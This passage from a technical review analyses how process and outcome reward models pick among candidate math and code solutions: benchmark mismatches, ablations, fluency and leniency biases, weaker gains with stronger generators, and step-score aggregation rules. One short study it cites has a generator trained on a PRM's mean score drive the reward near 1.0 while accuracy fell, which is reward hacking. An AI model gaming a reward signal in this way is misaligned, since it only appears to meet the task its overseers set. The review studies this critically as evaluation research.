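The first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the PRM with Monte Carlo labels has an inflated best-of-8 score because it tolerates flawed solutions.

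The reversal is fragile. About two-thirds of the 1.0-point lead over human labels comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the scores were 41.9% and 37.1%. The human labels also cover fewer solutions, all of them to MATH problems. The judge model and the Monte Carlo method labelled the same solutions, so comparing them is fairer, but the best-of-8 lead in that comparison is only 0.6 points. The Math-Shepherd labels do not fit the pattern, since they came last on both tests.

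In another experiment, the team varied how many of eight continuations had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Raising the requirement from one to all eight lowered both the ProcessBench score, from 40.2% to 29.5%, and the best-of-8 score, from 65.5% to 64.4%.

There is stronger evidence for the more modest claim that best-of-8 scores barely reflect how well a PRM finds errors. The four versions in the table differ by 27.6 points on ProcessBench but by only 1.6 on best-of-8. The team's 72-billion-parameter ORM beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 1.3 points on best-of-8, even though its F1 was only 38.9%, compared with 73.5% for the PRM. The ORM's much larger size may explain its lead, but a reader who saw only the best-of-8 scores could not tell which model was better at finding wrong steps.

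### When the final step has the lowest score

If researchers multiply step scores or take the minimum, one very low step score can give the whole solution a low score. In four of the eleven PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so Zhang and colleagues infer that these PRMs had shifted from scoring the process to scoring the outcome.

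Solutions in ProcessBench average five to nine steps, depending on the problem set, so the lowest score would fall on the last step 11% to 20% of the time by chance. The team's own two PRMs are within that range, but a share above 40% needs an explanation other than chance.

The PRM may be right, and the error may surface in the final step. Zheng and colleagues provide evidence against this as a general explanation. Their annotators placed a large proportion of first errors early, typically within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH and between the second and sixth on the harder sets. A PRM that marked down the first wrong step would usually give its lowest score well before the end.

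A PRM with Monte Carlo labels has a better excuse, because it learns to predict success. Let $V_t$ be the probability of reaching the right answer after the first t steps of a T-step solution. After the last step nothing remains to chance:

$$V_T = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the final answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

In a wrong solution, no earlier value can be lower than $V_T$. An early error may leave some chance of recovery until the solution gives its answer. A perfect predictor could therefore put its lowest score on the final step in every wrong solution, but would not be expected to do so in a right one. Roughly a third of the solutions in this experiment were wrong, so the lowest score could fall on the final step in up to about a third of solutions without indicating a malfunction. The shares for Skywork-PRM-7B and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, 42.2%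 and 44.5%, are not far above that level. The shares for the two EurusPRM models are far above it, at over 50%.

Accepting this explanation means accepting much of the original criticism, since predicting whether the answer will be right is what an ORM does. But it also means that a high share can't be used to distinguish a PRM that only grades the answer from one that detects an early error and keeps lowering its estimate.

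A low share is even weaker evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd gave the final step its lowest score in only 9.8% of solutions, yet it caught almost none of the flawed ones. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B was trained on the same kind of labels but had a share of 44.5%, so the underlying language model probably matters a good deal. A more useful measure would separate right answers from wrong ones and compare the position of the lowest score with the step that annotators marked.

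### Removing or replacing parts of the input

Another way to find out what a reward model relies on is to remove or replace part of its input and see whether its picks get worse. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested three PRMs and an ORM this way. They removed the question, removed half of the solution's steps, or paired the solution with a question from another problem. For the PRMs, they used the score of the last remaining step.

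The table gives the average gain in accuracy over a single answer, in percentage points, across four mathematics benchmarks. The two Skywork PRMs chose among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the other two reward models chose among eight from a much weaker Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Two of the paper's printed averages for Skywork-PRM-7B do not match the individual benchmark scores, so the gains below are calculated from those scores.

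| Reward model | Full input | No question | First half of steps removed | Second half of steps removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 8.2 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 4.9 | −1.6 |
| RLHFlow ORM, 8B | 10.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.8 | −0.9 |

Without the question, the reward models kept between 71% and 94% of their gain, so most of the gain requires no comparison between solution and question. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. This interpretation somewhat overstates the result. Solutions usually repeat the important numbers and conditions, so a careful human grader could also find many errors without seeing the question.

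The reward models use the question when one is present. Giving them the wrong question eliminated the gain for three of the four and halved it for the other. Changing only the numbers in the question also strongly shifted the scores of Skywork-PRM-1.5B, especially on GSM8K. A reward model that compared the solution with the question should react this way, because different numbers make the solution wrong, but so would one that only checked whether the numbers matched.

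Most surprisingly, the ORM still gained 7.8 points with the second half of the steps removed, three-quarters of its full gain. It could not simply recognize a right answer without the end of the solution, so something in the first half predicts success. This could be a correct setup or the confident style of a generator that knows how to solve this kind of problem. The Skywork PRMs lost a much larger share of their gain, but gains of two or three points are too small for fine comparisons.

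In a complementary test, Lee and colleagues kept the last step, which contains the answer, and replaced all earlier steps with steps from other solutions. An ORM that had memorized the answers, or that used only the last step, should have been unaffected. Instead, the ORMs became significantly worse at judging whether the answer was right, and the 7-billion-parameter versions declined more than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones. This is good evidence against pure answer memorization, but it does not establish that the ORMs follow the reasoning, because the borrowed steps also clash with the question and the final step, and a clash is easier to detect than a subtle error.

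To show whether a reward model checks the reasoning, a test has to make one step wrong while keeping it in line with the steps around it. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), two process reward models hardly reacted to changes in style but detected logical errors inconsistently.

### Fluent text and overcredited steps

Fluency is a plausible cue because a generator tends to write more predictable text about problems it can solve. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, examined fluency without a reward model. They chose the best of ten solutions by the generator's confidence, meaning how strongly its predictions favoured particular next words. They then recomputed this confidence with each step cut off from earlier steps, so that it depended only on the question and the wording within each step.

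In the paper's main table, accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 51.8% to 50.0% for a Qwen model, from 32.0% to 29.7% for a Llama model and from 32.4% to 32.1% for a Phi model. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by similar amounts and raised it for Phi. Kim and Kim conclude that confidence mostly reflects fluency.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the paper's text gives different averages from its tables, which leaves the size of the effects uncertain. Stable accuracy after the steps are cut apart is also informative only if confidence was a good way of choosing solutions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Phi's most confident solutions were right 21.7% of the time according to the table, while the text puts a random pick at 23.9%. On these figures, choosing by confidence gave no gain that cutting the steps apart could remove.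 Reward models, unlike confidence scores, also learn from labels of right and wrong, so the finding may not carry over to them.

There is more direct evidence that PRMs often give plausible wrong steps high scores. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report results on PRMBench, another benchmark with step labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which did so well on ProcessBench, accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones. They blame imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout. Zhang and colleagues trained this PRM on other data, so PRM800K can only illustrate the problem.

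Agrawal and colleagues then trained the PRM further on pairs of possible next steps, one correct and one wrong, that followed the same opening. They made extra wrong examples by presenting a later step from the same solution too early. The PRM now accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, but it rejected 12.7% of correct ones, up from 4.3%. Answer accuracy improved in their selection tests, which suggests that better step checking can raise the score. However, they chose answers by weighted voting and used only 100 problems from MATH500, so the size of the improvement is not a reliable estimate of the gain under best-of-n.

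They also derive a limit on what a lenient reward model can achieve. Suppose it can only accept or reject, accepts every right solution, and accepts a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones. If a share p of solutions is right, then with very many samples best-of-n amounts to a random choice among the accepted solutions, and its accuracy approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With p = 0.4 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the limit is 57%. Rejecting correct solutions lowers the limit if the reward model also accepts wrong ones. If the reward model in the example also rejected 30% of correct solutions, the limit would drop to 48%. Agrawal and colleagues' claim that such rejections only slow progress toward the limit holds only if the reward model never accepts a wrong solution.

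In a test that grades final answers, "right" in this formula means a right answer. Giving a wrong step a high score lowers the test score when it moves a solution with a wrong answer above one with a right answer, but it can raise the test score when the faulty solution ends in the right answer and the pool contains nothing better. In ProcessBench, which started from equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 3% of the faulty GSM8K solutions had the right answer, compared with 34% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. Scoring wrong steps leniently is therefore most likely to raise the test score on the hardest problems.

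## Why do gains shrink as generators get stronger?

The same reward model can add a lot to a weak generator and almost nothing to a strong one. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, so the reward model has fewer wrong answers to reject. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to detect. The smaller gain is evidence against the reward model only if it misses a larger share of the strong generator's mistakes than of the weak one's.

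### How the gain depends on accuracy

The two causes are easiest to separate with a reward model that only accepts or rejects. Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability p, and the tester returns a random solution from those the reward model accepts. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of right solutions it accepts, and TNR the true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions it rejects. Of all solutions, a share p·TPR are right and accepted, and a share (1−p)(1−TNR) are wrong and accepted. Accuracy after filtering is therefore

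$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

If TPR is 1, this is the limit that Agrawal and colleagues derived for a lenient reward model under best-of-n. Subtracting p gives the gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1)}{p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

The gain is zero when TPR and TNR add up to 1, as they do for a reward model that accepts at random, and negative when they add up to less than 1. The table gives three invented cases.

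| Accuracy before (%) | TPR | TNR | Accuracy after (%) | Gain (points) | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 73.8 | 23.8 | 48% |
| 90 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 96.4 | 6.4 | 64% |
| 90 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 91.2 | 1.2 | 12% |

When the generator's accuracy rises from 50% to 90% and TNR stays at 0.68, the gain drops from 23.8 points to 6.4 because there are far fewer errors to remove. The reward model actually cuts the error rate by more, 64% instead of 48%. When TNR also falls to 0.17, the reward model accepts most wrong solutions and the gain nearly disappears. The percentage cut in the error rate therefore distinguishes a stronger generator from a weaker reward model better than the gain in points does.

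The formula applies to one problem at a time, so average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't determine how much a reward model can help. A generator with 90% accuracy might solve every problem nine times out of ten, which leaves a lot of room for a reward model to raise accuracy. But if it always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest, no reward model can raise its accuracy.

### Mistakes that are harder to detect

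Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how detection changes with the generator. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and verifiers. They took 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 general knowledge problems and 901 verbal reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks, and each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The verifiers were ordinary language models prompted to examine a solution, explain their reasoning and judge the solution correct or incorrect.

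On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote but only 17% of those that Qwen3-32B wrote. The pattern was the same for nearly all the verifiers and in the other two domains. True positive rates changed much less. They were mostly above 0.7 already and approached 1.0 for the strongest generators.

A strong generator tends to make its mistakes on harder problems, which could have explained the fall. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong solution per problem from each generator. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. The fall also persisted with a 235-billion-parameter verifier, with two other prompts, and with two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict.

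Errors in the answer keys may exaggerate the shrinkage. If the key to a problem is wrong, a strong generator's answer may be marked as a mistake when it is correct, and a verifier is then right to accept it. The researchers rechecked apparent mistakes with several programs and two language models, which catches correct answers in an unusual format but not errors in the key.

They explain that weak generators make mistakes a reader can see on the surface. One problem asks for the probability that two people, each picking one of the first six primes at random, get an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the probability was 1. The right answer is 13/18, and Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution. Strong generators more often overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake, so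 the later steps don't reveal it.

To test this more broadly, they had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, elementary mistakes and missing final answers. It found fewer of these errors in solutions from stronger generators. The result fits the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini may overlook a contradiction in a polished solution for the same reason a verifier does.

Verifiers also wrongly rejected more correct solutions on harder problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected correct solutions when their own were wrong. GPT-4o, for example, rejected a correct probability of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5, and 39.1% of its wrongful rejections on hard problems contained a mistake of this kind. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, puts wrongful rejections in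 this experiment at 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

Moving to a harder benchmark when the generator improves therefore gives verifiers more wrong answers to catch, but also makes them reject more right ones. On the hardest verbal reasoning problems, verifiers even did worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and a verifier always picks the same wrong one. It rejects every right solution, and if the generator's mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of them. TPR is then 0 and TNR is 0.5, so filtering lowers accuracy.

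These rates also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of solutions, whereas a generator keeps changing during training. They suspect that the published rates understate the problem, but add that nobody has measured it directly during reinforcement learning.

### What filtering gained

Zhou and colleagues then measured how much filtering helped. GPT-4o judged all 64 solutions to each problem, and the score was the average accuracy of the ones it accepted. If it rejected all 64, they used the unfiltered accuracy.

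The gain from filtering was largest for weak to middling generators. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and 2.5 points after. This result is unusually favourable; over all the problems in a domain, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

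In mathematics, filtering improved strong generators' accuracy by at most 10 points at any difficulty. On the same 181 problems, filtering with GPT-4o removed about a quarter of Qwen3-4B's errors, but this raised its accuracy only from 93.8% to 95.4%. GPT-4o's advantage as a verifier over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also narrowed as generators got stronger, because neither verifier helped strong generators much. A test with a strong generator can therefore make a good verifier and a poor one look alike.

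Best-of-n with a trained reward model depends only on how the solutions to one problem rank, unlike filtering by yes-or-no verdicts. If a strong generator's polish raised the scores of all its solutions equally, a verifier with a fixed standard would accept more wrong solutions, but best-of-n would still pick the same one because the ranking would not change. A falling true negative rate therefore makes worse best-of-n selection likely but doesn't prove it.

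### Trained reward models and a larger generator

Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking on solutions from two generators. Their 72-billion-parameter PRM beat voting by 3.1 points on solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They also scored eight solutions per problem from the 72-billion-parameter version of that generator, for which voting averaged 70.2% and pass@8 was 77.5%.

The table shows each reward model's lead over voting in percentage points, first on all seven benchmarks and then without MMLU STEM.

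| | 7B generator, all | 72B generator, all | 7B generator, no MMLU STEM | 72B generator, no MMLU STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom | 8.5 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | +3.1 | +0.5 | +2.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | +2.7 | +0.6 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | +1.4 | −0.3 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | −1.3 | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
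| EurusPRM-Stage1 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −4.1 | −2.2 |

On all seven benchmarks, the 72-billion-parameter PRM's lead fell by 84%, while headroom fell by only 14%. The share of headroom it recovered dropped from 36% to 7%. If that share had stayed at 36%, its lead would still have been 2.7 points, so the smaller headroom explains little of the fall. The 7-billion-parameter PRM dropped below voting, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a PRM of that size struggles to supervise a 72-billion-parameter generator.

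The results on individual benchmarks make that explanation doubtful. The smaller PRM fell below voting only because of MMLU STEM, where it scored 76.4% against voting's 84.9%. Without that benchmark, both PRMs beat voting by 1.0 points with the larger generator, despite the tenfold difference in the PRMs' size. Unfamiliar solution styles are also an unlikely cause, since the team trained its PRMs on solutions from generators of both sizes.

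MMLU STEM behaved differently from the other benchmarks, and it is unclear why. With the larger generator, voting improved by 11.1 points, and all twelve reward models in the experiment did worse than voting. The 72-billion-parameter PRM went from 7.3 points above the vote to 2.6 below.

Most of the remaining fall comes from Minerva Math, where the same PRM went from 4.8 points above voting to 1.8 below. On the other five benchmarks, its average lead barely changed, from 1.9 points to 1.6. Leaving out the two benchmarks with the largest falls is bound to make the rest look steadier, so this does not show that the lead was stable. But the average fall depends so heavily on those two benchmarks that it is weak evidence that PRMs in general help less as generators get stronger.

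The weaker PRMs, by contrast, did better relative to voting when the generator was larger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and Skywork-PRM-7B, which lost to voting with the smaller generator, were slightly above it with the larger one on the benchmarks other than MMLU STEM. EurusPRM-Stage1 remained below voting, but its deficit nearly halved. When a strong generator gets most of its solutions right, poor ranking does less harm and good ranking helps less.

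In the same paper, QwQ-32B-Preview, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, selected solutions by comparing them two at a time in a knockout tournament. Excluding MMLU STEM, its lead over voting barely shrank, from 2.2 points with the smaller generator to 2.0 with the larger. On MMLU STEM, it did even worse than the PRMs, trailing voting by 11.3 points with the larger generator.

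### Choosing a weak generator on purpose

The gap between the best and worst best-of-8 scores across all twelve reward models and seven benchmarks shrank from 7.7 points with the smaller generator to 3.1 with the larger. This is a reason to use a weaker generator when ranking reward models.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark that gives a reward model a prompt with several replies, usually one good and three bad, and checks whether it scores the good one highest. To test whether a high score predicts good results in best-of-n, they had 113 reward models, mostly general-purpose ones, each choose among 16 replies to prompts from seven other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. The correlation between the models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and their average best-of-n scores was 0.87.

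All the replies came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early training stage of an open model. The team had also tried the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5-7B Instruct, but rejected them because so many of their 16 replies were right that it mattered little which one was chosen. With these models, a reward model's results on one task no longer predicted its results on another.

This is a sensible way to build a sensitive test, but it limits the conclusion. The correlation of 0.87 holds for a generator that the team chose because it gave clear results when stronger ones did not. The benchmark may not predict a reward model's performance as well with a stronger generator. The models that were too strong for this experiment had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and far stronger ones are now in everyday use.

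Including reward models of widely varying quality also strengthens the correlation. Malik and colleagues report results for each of 17 reward models, three of which did very badly. They had trained some of their reward models on reversed preferences to get poor performers for comparison. The correlation between the benchmark score and the best-of-16 score is about 0.92 across all 17 models, but about 0.66 without the three worst. The benchmark is thus better at identifying bad reward models than at ranking good ones, even with a weak generator.

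### Generators that reason at length

Many newer generators write a long chain of reasoning, with false starts and corrections, before giving a solution. *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven existing reward models on such output from Qwen3-8B, using 32 solutions to each of 260 competition problems. The problems came from six sets, and accuracy was averaged over the sets. A random pick scored 46.4% and the majority vote 54.2%. Six of the seven reward models did worse than the vote, and the seventh, EurusPRM, beat it by 0.3 points. Math-Shepherd scored 46.7%, only 0.3 points above a random pick.

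Mistakes were still common enough to matter here. Pass@32 averages 70.2% by the paper's counts of solved problems, which left 16 points of headroom. (The paper's printed average of 71.8% does not match those counts.) The existing reward models failed to recover that headroom.

A new scorer with only 0.6 billion parameters did better. It reads the generator's hidden states, the numbers the generator computes internally as it writes, instead of the text. It reached 58.8%, beating the vote by 4.6 points, or about 29% of the headroom. That lead is 13 problems, with 137 solved against the vote's 124.

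Yu and colleagues trained this scorer on Qwen3-8B's own solutions. The other reward models had no comparable chance to learn from those solutions, which may explain part of this scorer's advantage. Its success also does not show that it checks the steps. It scores each step, but in training the researchers gave every step in a solution the same label, based only on whether the final answer was right.

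The best counter-evidence comes from *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026). Their selector is a language model that reads all the candidate solutions together, reasons about them and picks the best. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter version with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for picking a correct solution. They used training problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved less than half the time, and at most half the candidates for each problem were correct.

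They then gave it eight solutions at a time from Qwen3-1.7B and from two stronger generators whose solutions it had not been trained on. The table shows its accuracy averaged over three sets of competition problems.

| Generator | Majority vote (%) | Trained selector (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Lead over voting (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0 | 51.8 | 61.1 | 4.8 | 34% |
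| Qwen3-4B | 67.5 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 2.3 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.2 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 3.3 | 43% |

The selector's lead over the vote was smaller with the stronger generators, but so was the headroom, and the share of headroom it recovered did not steadily decline. We would expect this if mistakes became rarer without becoming harder for this selector to detect. The selector had less than a quarter as many parameters as the largest generator, so a selector can beat the vote without being as large as the generator.

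But the three sets contain only 90 problems in total, so a lead of 3.3 points amounts to three problems. Most of the lead comes from one set, HMMT25, which is taken from a university-run competition for high-school students. With the 8-billion-parameter generator, the selector averaged 56.3% on that set over eight runs, compared with 50.0% for voting and a ceiling of 56.7%.

The results differ for programming problems. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so there is no plain majority vote, and the natural floor is single-sample accuracy. The gap between that floor and pass@8 varied little with the generator. It was 12.1 points for the smallest, 14.3 for the middle one and 11.2 for the largest. An 8-billion-parameter selector with no special training recovered 64% of the gap with the smallest generator, 29% with the middle one and 22% with the largest. On the mathematics problems,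 the same selector recovered 69%, 62% and 73% of the gap measured from the same floor.

For code, then, the selector became worse at finding correct solutions even though the candidates still included them. Mathematics may have differed because a selector that sees eight final answers side by side can count how often each one appears, which it can't do with programs. Counting can't explain the whole result in mathematics, because the selector beat the vote there, but it could have kept the selector's accuracy up as mistakes became harder to detect.

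## How does the rule for combining step scores change the result?

The aggregation rule combines a PRM's step scores into a single number, which best-of-n uses to rank the solution. Researchers choose the rule separately from the PRM, so two teams can run the same PRM on the same solutions and report different accuracies.

### Five rules and three solutions

Take a solution with T steps and scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$, which usually lie between 0 and 1. These are the common rules:

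| Rule | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_t s_t$ | Each score is the probability that the step is correct, given that the earlier steps are |
| Minimum | $\min_t s_t$ | A solution is only as good as its worst step |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | Good steps can make up for bad ones |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_t s_t\right)^{1/T}$ | Scores multiply, but length should not count |
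| Last step | $s_T$ | The last score already takes the whole solution into account |

Multiplying the step scores has the clearest justification. If each score is the accurate probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product equals the probability that the whole solution is correct, even when the steps are not independent. Taking the minimum requires only that scores mean the same thing across solutions.

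The mean is the most forgiving rule, because extra good steps dilute a bad one. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) trained a generator to answer medical questions, using the mean of a PRM's step scores as the reward. The reward rose to nearly 1.0, but accuracy eventually fell 0.9 points below its starting point. With the minimum as the reward, accuracy stayed above the starting point. In best-of-n, the generator does not adapt to the PRM, so the danger is smaller, but a long solution with one fatal error can still have a high mean.

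Three invented solutions show how far the rules can disagree. Solution A has ten steps, B has 30 and C has five.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Geometric mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine at 0.97, then 0.995 | 0.756 | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.972 | **0.995** |
| B | Thirty at 0.98 | 0.545 | **0.980** | **0.980** | **0.980** | 0.980 |
| C | One at 0.80, four at 0.99 (including the last) | **0.768** | 0.800 | 0.952 | 0.949 | 0.990 |

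Solution C ranks first under the product rule, A under the last-step rule, and B under the other three rules. If only one of the three solutions has the right answer, whether the test records a success depends on the rule.

The product picks C, even though C contains the step with the lowest PRM score. C is the better choice if the scores are accurate probabilities, because it then has a 23% chance of containing an error, compared with 45% for B. But B is better if this PRM gives 0.98 to any sound step and 0.80 only to steps where it has detected a problem. The right rule depends on what the scores mean, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

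### The product penalizes length

Every step that scores below 1 lowers the product, even if the step is correct. To match C's 0.768, each of B's 30 steps would have to score about 0.991. A PRM that gives every correct step 0.99 instead of 1 lowers the product by 5% for a five-step solution and by 26% for a 30-step one. The product also depends on formatting, since merging two steps into one removes a factor.

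If a PRM gives 0.98 to every step of every solution, all the solutions to a problem tie under the other four rules, and best-of-n becomes a random pick. Under the product, best-of-n always picks the solution with the fewest steps. If solutions with fewer steps are right more often than longer ones to the same problem, this PRM will beat a random pick even though its scores don't depend on the reasoning. Researchers who use the product can measure this effect by also reporting the accuracy of always picking the solution with the fewest steps.

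The minimum also depends on length, though less directly. Suppose a PRM scores a random 5% of sound steps below 0.9. A sound five-step solution then has a 23% chance of containing at least one such score, and a sound 30-step solution has a 79% chance.

In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) studied the effect of deleting a step. If the other scores stay the same, deleting step k adds $-\log s_k$ to the logarithm of the product, so the product rises whenever $s_k$ is below 1. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below it, and the minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single lowest. If a solution with scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 loses the third step, its product rises by 43%, from 0.454 to 0.648, and its geometric mean by 5%, from 0.821 to 0.865. However, a real PRM rescores the shortened text and may detect the missing step.

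To test whether PRMs detect a missing step, Zheng added copies of solutions with one step deleted to pools of 32 and rescored the pools with seven reward models. On average over 14 pairings of reward model and benchmark, the selection switched to the shortened copy 9.9 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The gap was much smaller with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On 302 MATH-500 problems, the selection switched 17 times under the product and 11 times under the geometric mean, a difference that could be chance.

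In the same study, changing the rule often changed the chosen solution but barely changed the best-of-n score. On unedited pools scored with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the product and the geometric mean picked different solutions to 216 of 500 MATH-500 problems. The product's picks were right on 372 problems and the geometric mean's on 369. Among the 216 disagreements, both picks were right in 149 and both were wrong in 54, leaving only 13 problems where one pick was right and the other wrong. On GSM8K, the rules disagreed on 121 of 500 problems, and each rule's picks were right on 447.

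The two rules therefore often select solutions with different reasoning but the same test result. The different reasoning may be equally good. People compared solutions that the product rule and another rule had picked from unedited pools, and in 374 of 420 comparisons most judges had no preference.

### Does the best rule depend on the labels?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the training labels. A PRM trained on human or judge labels estimates whether each step is correct, so it makes sense to multiply its scores or take the lowest. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates the chance of eventual success given everything written so far, so multiplying its scores counts the same information repeatedly. Its last score should be the best guide because it covers the whole solution.

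In an invented example, a correct solution starts with an unusual approach that the generator rarely finishes, and a PRM with Monte Carlo labels scores its steps 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. A wrong solution starts conventionally but later goes wrong, and its steps score 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The wrong solution ranks higher by the product of the scores (0.147 to 0.108) and by the minimum (0.5 to 0.3), while the correct one ranks higher by the last score (0.9 to 0.5). The early scores were reasonable when the PRM gave them, but they are out of date by the end of the solution.

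The argument applies only to imperfect PRMs. A perfect predictor of success gives every wrong solution a last score of 0, so the product, the minimum and the last score would all rank correct solutions above wrong ones. Hard labels also weaken the argument, because an unusual but workable opening gets a label of 1, not 0.3.

When a PRM is trained on correctness labels, using the last step's score for the whole solution is risky. If step 2 contains an error and the later steps follow properly from it, the final step may look fine on its own. The training data can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first wrong one from their own training set, because the validity of those later steps no longer mattered. A PRM trained on such data has no examples of how to score the end of a solution that has already gone wrong.

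*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that earlier experiments by Lightman and colleagues, who trained their PRM on human labels, also found little difference between the product and the minimum. The two rules give similar scores when a PRM is confident that most steps are correct. For example, nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 have a minimum of 0.30 and a product of 0.27.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also tested using the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. This rule did not do very well for reward models trained on PRM800K's human labels, but it did much better for those trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels and for hybrids trained on both outcomes and steps.

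Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, trained a PRM on soft Monte Carlo labels, with 16 continuations per step, for solutions from Google's PaLM 2-S*. On MATH, they compared using the minimum of the step scores, their product, and the last step's score, and the last step's score did best. Earlier work had favoured the minimum, and they attribute the difference to their soft labels.

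They also pointed out that this rule in effect uses the PRM as an ORM, since only the final score counts. Their PRM still did better than an ORM trained from the same base model. They suggest that learning from step labels may have given the model a better internal representation of solutions, and so improved its final score. If so, the step labels helped in training, but the result is not evidence that scoring each step helps to select a solution.

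### Three rules on the same solutions

Zhang and colleagues published best-of-8 results for eleven PRMs under three rules for combining step scores. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over their seven benchmarks for solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Majority voting scored 66.2% on the same solutions.

| PRM | Source of step labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
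| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 |
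| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and judge | 68.5 | **69.3** | 69.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | Not stated | **65.0** | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Not stated | **65.6** | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Derived from an ORM | 58.8 | 61.6 | **62.5** |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Derived from an ORM | 58.9 | 62.0 | **63.0** |

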